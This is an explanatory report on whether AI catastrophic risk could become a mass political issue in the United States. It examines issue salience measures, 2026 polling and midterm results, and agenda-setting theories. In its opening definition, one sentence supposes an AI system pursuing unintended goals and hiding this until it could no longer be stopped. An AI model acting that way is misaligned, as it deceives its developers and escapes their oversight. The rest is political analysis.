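# What conditions would turn AI catastrophic risk into a mass political issue

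## What makes something a mass political issue?

A mass political issue is one that many people rank among the most important, that parties compete over, and that can change how people vote. Inflation and immigration have been mass issues in recent American elections. Most of what governments regulate, such as accounting standards and company mergers, never becomes one. The risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because in many polls most people say it worries them, but few vote on it.

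AI catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction, through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to design a pathogen. Rival militaries might hand decisions to automated weapons, which then escalate a fight that nobody chose. Thieves might steal a dangerous system from a developer with poor safety habits. A system far more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they never intended, and conceal this until they could no longer stop it. The definition excludes near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills and danger to children from chatbots.

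Experts disagree about how large the risk is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared chatbots' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

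Estimates also depend heavily on definitions and assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but its examples of catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, a far lower bar than extinction.

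Survey results also depend on the form of the question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024, asking them to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% wrote about existential risk, and another 4% about keeping AI aligned and under control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the result as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. It does show that few researchers put extinction first, but not that the others think the risk is negligible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation.

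### Concern, salience, politicisation and polarisation

The difference between the researchers' two sets of answers is the difference between concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster raises a subject. Salience is how much weight people give a subject, unprompted or against rival issues, when they judge politics and vote. A person can be very worried about twenty things at once, but attention is limited, so issues compete for salience. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison explain in Good Authority (2024) that an economic crisis or a pandemic can push immigration out of voters' minds even though nothing about immigration has changed. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) found scholars' use of the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

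Politicisation is the process by which a subject becomes a matter of open public and party conflict. According to *Politicisation and Democracy*, the process starts when someone marks a subject as collectively relevant and therefore open to dispute. Polarisation is the division of opinion on an issue along party lines. Some researchers count polarisation as a component of politicisation, but either can occur without the other. For example, voters of all parties want lower inflation and no party campaigns to raise it, but parties still fight over which of them can bring prices under control. An issue can also be polarised without being politicised, as when Republicans and Democrats give pollsters different answers about a subject that no candidate mentions.

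Global warming in the United States in 2009 is a good example of high concern with low salience. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson et al., 2011) describes a national survey in which respondents were randomly given one of four versions of a question. Of those asked the traditional version, about the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. The environmental share rose to 7% among those asked about the world instead of the country, and to 14% among those asked about the world's future problems. When respondents were asked about the most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named anything else, and the share naming the economy fell to 10%. In a separate telephone survey, 76% wanted the federal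 government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into future problems of this kind.

AI catastrophe is also a future and worldwide danger, so the traditional wording will tend to understate how much people care about it. The traditional wording is still a reasonable guide to elections, because voters choose a government for the next few years. A candidate in 2009 had better reason to talk about jobs than about the climate of 2050.

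### How researchers measure salience

Pollsters have used the open "most important problem" question since George Gallup developed it in the 1930s. Its great merit is that nobody suggests an answer. Its weakness is that it mixes two things, as Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed with a standard model of voting. In a simplified form, a voter's liking for a politician is

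U = a + B × (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + …)

where each d is the distance between what the voter wants on an issue and where the politician stands, and each b is the weight the voter gives that issue. The weights add up to 1, and B is negative, so that distance lowers support. Importance, strictly speaking, is the weight b. But a "problem" is something that is going badly, which is a matter of distance: how far conditions or policy are from what the voter wants. The most important problem is therefore the issue with the largest product of weight and distance.

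A voter might give prices a weight of 0.6 and AI a weight of 0.4. If prices are 5 units from what she wants and AI policy is 6 units away, multiplying weight by distance gives 3.0 for prices and 2.4 for AI, so she names prices. If inflation then eases and the distance on prices shrinks to 3, the score for prices falls to 1.8 and she names AI, although she cares about it as much as before. The share of voters naming AI could therefore rise because of good economic news or fall because of a war. Allowing only one answer also distorts the results, since an issue that every voter placed second would score zero.

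In American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that more people named the economy as the most important problem when leading economic indicators weakened. Asking about the most important "issue" instead does little to remove this effect, since Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings draw very similar answers. It is also unclear whose priorities people report. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished the issue that matters most to the respondent from the one the respondent thinks tops the national agenda, and some answers may simply reflect the news.

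How low a score looks also depends on the top score it is compared with. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, which draws on surveys from October 2023 to May 2025, reports that only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave even the most common term, "inflation". The 49% for the economy in 2009 came during a severe downturn and combined several answers into one broad category. A score of 1% is small compared with either figure, but it looks much smaller next to 49%.

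Forced ranking avoids some of these problems. Respondents put a list of issues in order, so they cannot call everything vital, and an issue in second place still registers. But the pollster chooses the list, so an issue that nobody would have mentioned still gets a rank, and that rank depends on which other issues are included. Some researchers now try "quadratic voting", in which respondents have a fixed number of points to use on votes, and each extra vote for the same issue takes more points than the one before. This measures how strongly people care better than a simple ranking does, but it takes respondents longer.

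Prompted importance ratings are the easiest to collect and the least informative about votes. The pollster names an issue and asks people to rate it from "not at all important" to "extremely important". If the ratings measured the weight b, people who rated an issue highly should choose candidates closer to them on it. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, looked for this pattern in ratings from the 1980 National Election Study, a large academic survey of American voters, and did not find it. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison repeated the search on seven American election studies between 1980 and 2008, and also ran an experiment in which people chose between invented candidates with randomly varied positions. Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) reports that they found at most very qualified evidence that stated importance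 affected people's choices. People may sincerely feel that an issue matters to them and still misjudge why they voted as they did.

### One electorate, three percentages

Measures of public concern about AI can differ widely even when voters answer truthfully. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, 700 tell a pollster they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 500 say AI affects their vote. For each of these 500, AI does carry some weight in that choice, but perhaps only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for prices.

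Suppose that in an electorate of 1,000 people, 700 say they are concerned about AI and 500 say it affects their vote. Of those 500, 300 prefer a party for other reasons, so strongly that no position on AI could change their vote. Another 120 see no difference between the candidates on AI, so the issue can't affect their choice however much they care about it. Another 70 already preferred the candidate whose position on AI they like better. The remaining 10, or 1% of the electorate, would have voted differently if not for AI.

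Ten voters in 1,000 can change the result in a close seat. If all ten switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 20 votes, or two percentage points, but if five switch in each direction, the margin stays the same. The direction of the movement therefore matters as much as its size, and a poll that reports only the 1% doesn't show the direction.

### Four tests

Four tests together can establish that a subject has become a mass political issue: people keep naming it as an issue over time, parties compete over it, it affects votes or candidates, and people take part in organised action on it. No single poll can establish this, because the measures diverge so widely.

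A mass political issue has to hold a sustained place among the public's concerns, because a burst of news can be mistaken for a lasting change. Covid-19 became the top concern of voters around the world in 2020, but economic worries overtook it again after 2021. AI would pass this test if a noticeable share of people kept naming it unprompted for a year or more, through other crises. About 7% of people name inflation, on a narrow count, so a steady few per cent for AI would already be substantial.

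Party competition requires parties or their leading candidates to use the issue to argue for themselves and against their opponents. They need not take opposite sides. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters think that party is the most competent to handle it, and rivals can contest that reputation while sharing the goal. A safety bill that both parties pass but don't mention in their campaigns does not meet this requirement.

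Effects on votes or candidates are the hardest to establish because people's own accounts are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly vary candidates' positions, or from comparing election results in otherwise similar districts where the issue featured in only one race. Effects can also appear before anyone votes, if a politician enters a race, drops out or changes position because of AI.

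Organised participation, meaning joining groups, giving money, writing to representatives or marching, can make up for small numbers. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one subject. In their account, American gun control measures with majority support in the polls keep failing because the opponents, though fewer, include many people who vote on guns alone. Similarly, a majority that favours AI regulation in polls could lose to a smaller group that cares more.

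### Policy without a mass public

Governments also act on subjects that pass none of these tests. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers lead to layoffs and reorganisations, yet the public rarely pays attention to the rules, and parties and legislatures largely stay out of making them. Company managers, who know and care about the subject, strongly influence the rules that result. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

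Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that the public has a finite attention span, so voters can discipline governments on only a few issues at a time. On the rest, officials rely on experts, many of whom work for the firms concerned or owe their appointment to them. AI seems to fit this pattern well because a few companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge. Business usually does better when the public is not paying attention, but there are exceptions. Danish trade unions have done well out of quiet bargaining, and Swiss business associations won a very public vote on an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

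Some campaigners go further and argue that without large-scale public mobilisation, American AI policy will by default favour the industry and faster development (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They work for organisations that want such mobilisation, and the research they cite supports a more modest claim, that elites and institutions mostly decide when salience is low. Those elites and institutions can choose restraint. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. No election had been fought over AI when, on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models that Anthropic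 had already released.

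## How close is AI risk to being one?

By December 2026, AI catastrophic risk was a common worry in the United States, but it was not a mass political issue. In September, about three-quarters of Americans told a pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. After the midterm elections of 3 November, another pollster reported that AI had driven 1% of votes. AI in general comes closer to passing the four tests than catastrophic risk does, mainly because of local opposition to data centres.

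### How worried Americans are

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, had the most direct question. It found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 38% is a better measure of strong worry than the combined 73%, because a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

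The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September, asking how large the risk from AI is. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

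These categories have no numbers attached, so an AI researcher who gives the median estimate of 5% might well call the risk moderate, or even significant. "Almost certain" is harder to interpret, because some people may have meant that AI will destroy humanity and others only that it will be able to.

Some people discount the warnings as marketing. In the Politico poll, 26% said AI leaders talk about extinction to make their products look more powerful, while about half thought the leaders believe what they say. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none.

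Polls also differ on which danger worries people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The two results are compatible, since a person can worry about both dangers but worry more about misuse. Concern about loss of control can therefore look like a majority view in one survey and a minority view in another even if no one has changed their mind. A reported rise or fall in concern means little unless the pollster asked the same question both times.

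Other widely reported figures are about AI in general. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 73% worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent "serious harm to society". The headline called this "disaster", but mass unemployment would also count as serious harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. In that poll, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These answers could also reflect concerns other than catastrophe. A truck driver interviewed for the story said his main concern was job losses, including his own.

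### What they want done about it

Support for action is broad but weakens as the action becomes more drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

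Part of the variation comes from how pollsters treat people without a firm view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, compared with the 77% who chose slowing or stopping it in the Quinnipiac poll. But only 13% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said slowing it would be a bad thing, and the remaining third were unsure or did not answer. Many people probably have no settled opinion on the pace of AI development and will pick a cautious answer if a pollster offers several.

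Most of these questions mention few drawbacks. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development, but a voter who already thinks AI is moving too fast may not see that as a drawback. Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important, and 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. None of these questions tests what would happen in a campaign, when opponents of a safety law would say that it destroys jobs or hands victory to China.

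### Has concern grown?

Americans were turning against AI before September 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In a separate series by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. This reversed two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Using AI does not seem to remove the worry, since 48% of daily users said they were worried, compared with half of all Americans.

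The September news barely changed these general measures. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who say AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. But that rise could be chance, because the margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 for the difference between two.

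Worry about extinction may have moved more. The polling company YouGov headlined its survey of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 the worried share has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed level among conservatives. In Politico's September poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, while 27% in a June poll thought extinction likely. The ten-point gap does not measure the change in worry, because the questions differed and the June poll covered registered voters instead of all adults.

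### Where AI ranks

That June poll is the most useful source on the gap between concern and salience, because the same people answered both kinds of question. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as an important issue.

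The difference between 27% and 25% implies that only about 2% of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters put AI in their top two but did not expect extinction, which is 5% to 6% of the 73% who did not expect it. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to whether a voter gave AI priority.

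Jain's title suggests that these voters don't care, but there are other explanations. Some may expect extinction so far in the future that the next Congress will make little difference. Others may feel powerless, like the truck driver in the Associated Press story, who brought up the film *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Some may see no candidate who would act differently from the rest, and others may tick "likely" in a survey without much thought.

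These explanations have different political consequences. If voters feel powerless or see no difference between the candidates, a credible politician with a plan could turn their worry into votes. If they were answering casually, there is much less worry to turn into votes. A poll that only counts how many people hold each view can't distinguish these cases.

Senior congressional staff also expected AI to matter little in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 6% of them chose AI or data centres as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, with little difference between the parties. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93%, and energy by 14%. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a candidate whose staff think voters are not interested in AI is less likely to give voters a reason to vote on it.

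AI was often in the news that autumn, but other issues got more coverage and ranked highest in voter polls. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been the top issue in its polling for four years and had just reached its highest level of importance yet. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, published by Gallup on 29 October, put the economy, health care and the war with Iran at the top. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that the economy also came first in Pew Research Center polling, and that clear majorities of voters in both parties said the future of democracy was very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a similar result from AP-NORC, with the economy and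 living costs well ahead of AI.

The election was also largely about the president. For *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Donald Trump's approval was 30%, and 44% of voters saw their vote as a vote against him. As Wlezien's model implies, AI could move up the rankings if prices settle and the war ends, even without a new warning or accident.

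### Did AI drive 1% of votes, or many more?

The post-election figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar on 10 November that "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The option covered AI as a whole. Some who chose it were presumably thinking of jobs, electricity bills or children, so the share who voted mainly on catastrophic risk was probably below 1%.

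A different question after the same election could have produced a majority who said AI affected their vote. Cygnal ranked AI against other possible reasons for a vote. If a pollster instead asks voters whether AI played any part in their decision, they can say yes to AI and also to prices, health care and the war. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many of them could truthfully say that AI mattered to their vote, even if prices decided it.

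A report that most voters "cited AI" could mean that they chose it over other issues or merely that they agreed it mattered. The 1% figure is the better guide to what decided the election, but it relies on voters' own accounts and could be too low if AI shaped their views of the economy or of whether politicians stand up to large companies.

Cygnal's other result suggests more passive support. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters also wanted new regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Politicians could probably regulate AI without angering many voters,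 or leave it alone without losing many.

Conversations with voters suggest that they rarely bring up extinction first. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar about young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. The voters he heard from were angrier about the world moving faster and slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI had done. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. A teacher interviewed by the Associated Press wanted protection for children and for privacy. In Mills's account of the webinar, the only speaker who raised existential risk was Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. This evidence is anecdotal, and campaign staff hear about the subjects they ask about, but it fits the low rankings.

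### The four tests in December 2026

These conclusions apply to the United States. American polls can't settle the question for Britain or any other country, where the parties, the economy and the size of the AI industry differ.

AI catastrophic risk is not yet a sustained public concern. In June, only 6% of voters put any AI issue in their top two, and AI came last in Cygnal's post-election poll. Even if the September news produced a lasting increase in salience, that increase could not satisfy this year-long test before September 2027.

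The parties have begun to compete over AI, but neither is campaigning on catastrophic risk. Trump backs fast development and has dismissed warnings of extinction. The dispute does not divide neatly by party, since those calling for federal action include both Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle it. The Democrats have an opening, because 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but they have not yet persuaded most voters that they would do better.

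AI's effect on votes is unproven, and its effects on candidates concern data centres. Mamo said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centre development as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, although he had not seen their internal polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the results do not show whether the change helped. If the governors were responding to voters, AI had a political effect, but this is not evidence that anyone was voting to prevent a catastrophe.

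AI does best on the test of organised participation. The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, and such measures need people to draft them, campaign for them and turn out. Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centres. But voters were also concerned about electricity bills and water, and we cannot infer from a vote against a local data centre how many people would join, donate or march to prevent human extinction. AI catastrophic risk has not passed this test either, but the contests show that large numbers of people can be mobilised over AI when it affects where they live.

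## How do issues break through, according to agenda-setting theory?

Governments hear about far more problems than they can deal with. At any moment, officials and the people who work closely with them take only a short list of subjects seriously. Political scientists call this list the agenda, and they use agenda-setting theory to explain how subjects get onto it and why they drop off. A place on the agenda does not guarantee a law, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats reaching the agenda and adopting a policy as separate puzzles. Obstacles to reaching the agenda include policymakers' limited time, competing demands, political disagreements and outside shocks.

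Most of the best-known models come from studies of American domestic politics between the 1950s and the 1990s. They therefore fit parliaments controlled by one party less well than they fit systems like the American one, where a campaigner who fails in one committee can try another committee, a court or a state.

### The losing side widens the fight

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight. A few people fight while a crowd watches. The crowd is much larger and is not neutral, so the result depends on who joins in. The winning side wants the crowd to stay out, while the losing side has good reason to call for help. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on the book, describes this as a struggle between the "privatization" and the "socialization" of issues.

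Bringing more people into a conflict can change who wins, but it is risky, so it makes most sense for people who expect to lose anyway. Suppose ten people are voting on a rule for testing AI models, and the rule is losing by seven to three. If a newspaper story brings in 100 more people and 60 of them want the rule, it wins by 63 to 47, although none of the original ten has changed their mind. If only 40 of the newcomers want it, it loses by 67 to 43.

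The crowd is also not a fair sample of the public. Schattschneider was attacking the pluralist theory that competing interest groups together represent everyone, and Wikisum's *Schattschneider* gives the book's key line as "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". People won't join just any fight, either. In an earlier article, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), he wrote that we cannot help caring about something if it is "big enough, and near enough". An AI catastrophe is big enough for anyone to care about, but it may not seem as near as a data centre at the end of the road.

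Parties that are losing on the existing issues also have a reason to raise new ones. In *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt studied European "challenger" parties, which have not held government office. A large party that wins on the existing issues has little reason to bring up a new one, especially one that divides its own supporters. A challenger has little to lose, so it picks a subject that the large parties neglect, takes a position clearly different from theirs, and hopes to attract voters whom they cannot win back without offending others. Green parties did this with the environment, and parties on the right did it with immigration and European integration. The UK Independence Party won only one seat in the 2015 general election, but its issue split the governing Conservatives, who in 2016 held a referendum on leaving the European Union.

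A new issue is therefore most useful to a challenger when rivals cannot easily copy the challenger's position. This makes it hard to build a political career on AI safety, because large majorities of both parties' voters favour safety standards and either party could adopt them. A promise to stop AI development would be harder to copy but would attract fewer voters. In the American two-party system, the most likely challengers are party factions and primary candidates. Their effect on party unity is a subject for theories of polarisation.

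### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle that has more to do with the news and boredom than with the problems themselves.

In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public later takes an interest. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", often after a dramatic series of events, when people are both frightened and confident that the country can soon solve the problem. In the third stage, they gradually realise what a solution would require of them, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit people, often millions of them. Smog, for instance, comes from cars that their owners want to keep. In the fourth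 stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then, another problem is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm mostly survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to have three traits. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, as when television stopped showing riots every night.

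Catastrophic risk from AI has the first trait in an extreme form, because nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe. It also has the second, since the same development that creates the danger brings profits to companies and useful products to their customers. The third is less certain, because each new AI system gives reporters something to write about, as traffic jams did not. On balance, Downs's model predicts that the alarm of September 2026 will fade, but perhaps more slowly than alarm about poverty or public transport.

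The issue-attention cycle has held up fairly well for government activity. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s, which in their data run to mid-1982, accounted for 67% of the changes in environmental organisations and 54% of those in energy. The peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

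But activity did not fall back to its starting level. In five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the decades before and after the peak, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Some of that may reflect the growth of the federal government. The higher level also helps answer a question they say Downs left unclear, which is whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. If they realise them afterwards, an agency with staff, a budget and clients already exists, and it will defend itself.

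Public opinion on the environment, Downs's own example, followed a similar course. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of polling, found that pollution and ecology largely disappeared from people's answers about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection lasted. A short period of high salience could be enough for a campaign that wants lasting rules, provided the rules pass during it.

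### A remedy has to be waiting

Which policies pass depends on which proposals are ready. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon did 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He found that problems, proposals and politics developed largely independently, and he called them three streams. Their accounts did not match the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, compare solutions and choose the best.

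The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to think the government should address. A condition can enter it when a regularly published number gets worse, a disaster draws attention to it, or officials hear that an existing programme is failing. In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics and congressional staff circulate and revise proposals for years. The proposals that last are technically workable, fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes of government or of control in Congress.

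A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change creates an opportunity for a proposal. Some windows are predictable, such as when Congress has to renew an expiring law, while others open without warning. Someone then has to connect the streams by persuading politicians that the proposal addresses the problem and that supporting it will benefit them. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, or "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). One policy analyst told him that they are "like surfers waiting for the big wave" (quoted in Crossley 2022, *The opening of a policy window*). They invest time, money or reputation in the hope of a later return, which could be a policy they believe in, a promotion or the pleasure of taking part.

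Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows of opportunity for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to design a solution from scratch, so they conclude that a solution may have to be ready before the problem gets attention.

In Kingdon's model, presidents, party leaders and the news media mostly affect which subjects the government takes up, while less visible specialists mostly affect which options it considers. A campaign that frightens the public about AI but has no bill ready may therefore help pass someone else's bill, written earlier and for a different purpose.

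### Long calm and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the different observation that policy on most subjects barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal within a few years. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* notes that the same institutions produce both "a plethora of small accommodations" and a significant number of radical departures. A good explanation therefore has to account for the stability as well as the rapid change.

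In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones attributed periods of stable policy to policy monopolies. A policy monopoly is a small group of officials, legislators and businesses that controls decisions on a subject. It is supported by a policy image, a mixture of facts and feelings about what the policy is for, which makes outsiders content to leave the subject alone. Opponents try to break the monopoly by changing the image, the venue or both. A venue is any institution with the authority to decide, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state government.

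Pesticides are a good example. After the Second World War, people saw them as chemicals that protected crops and stopped malaria. The Department of Agriculture both promoted and regulated them, and farm-state members of Congress oversaw the department. Then people began to object to mass spraying from aircraft, and Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage to wildlife. Once people saw pesticides as dangerous as well as useful, the issue was no longer only about farming. Environmental lawyers went to court, and in 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency took over responsibility for pesticides. It banned most uses of DDT two years later.

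The process reinforces itself because a worse image gives a new institution a reason to claim the subject, and hearings or trials there spread that image further. Availability cascades, in which repetition makes a danger seem more likely, can work in a similar way. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) used the term "subsystem collapse" for changes that let in interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry".

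Attention can help or hurt an industry, depending on its tone. Baumgartner and Jones found that waves of enthusiasm tend to create agencies and subsidies that serve an industry, while waves of criticism tend to break up the arrangements that protect it. If news about AI surged because of excitement about cures and growth, the government might create a body to help AI companies build faster. Safety campaigners would then have to break up a new policy monopoly.

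The best statistical evidence for this pattern of calm and bursts comes from budgets. If each year's budget were last year's plus many small, independent adjustments, then the yearly percentage changes, plotted on a chart, would form roughly a bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested this in *Policy Punctuations* (1998) on US budget authority from 1947 to 1995, adjusted for inflation and divided into programme categories. The changes did not form a bell curve. Far more of them were tiny than a bell curve would allow, far more were huge, and fewer were moderate. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis:

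K = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ s⁴

Here x is a yearly change, m is the average change and s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. A bell curve has a K of 3, and a higher K usually means a sharper peak and fatter tails.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yearly budget changes, 96 are rises or falls of 2%, split evenly, and the other four are rises or falls of 50%, also split evenly. The average change is zero, the standard deviation is about 10.2 percentage points and the kurtosis (K) is about 23. In a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a change of 50% or more in either direction would happen about once in a million times, rather than four times in a hundred. Someone who watched a programme with this pattern for ten years would probably see only small changes and conclude that large ones were impossible.

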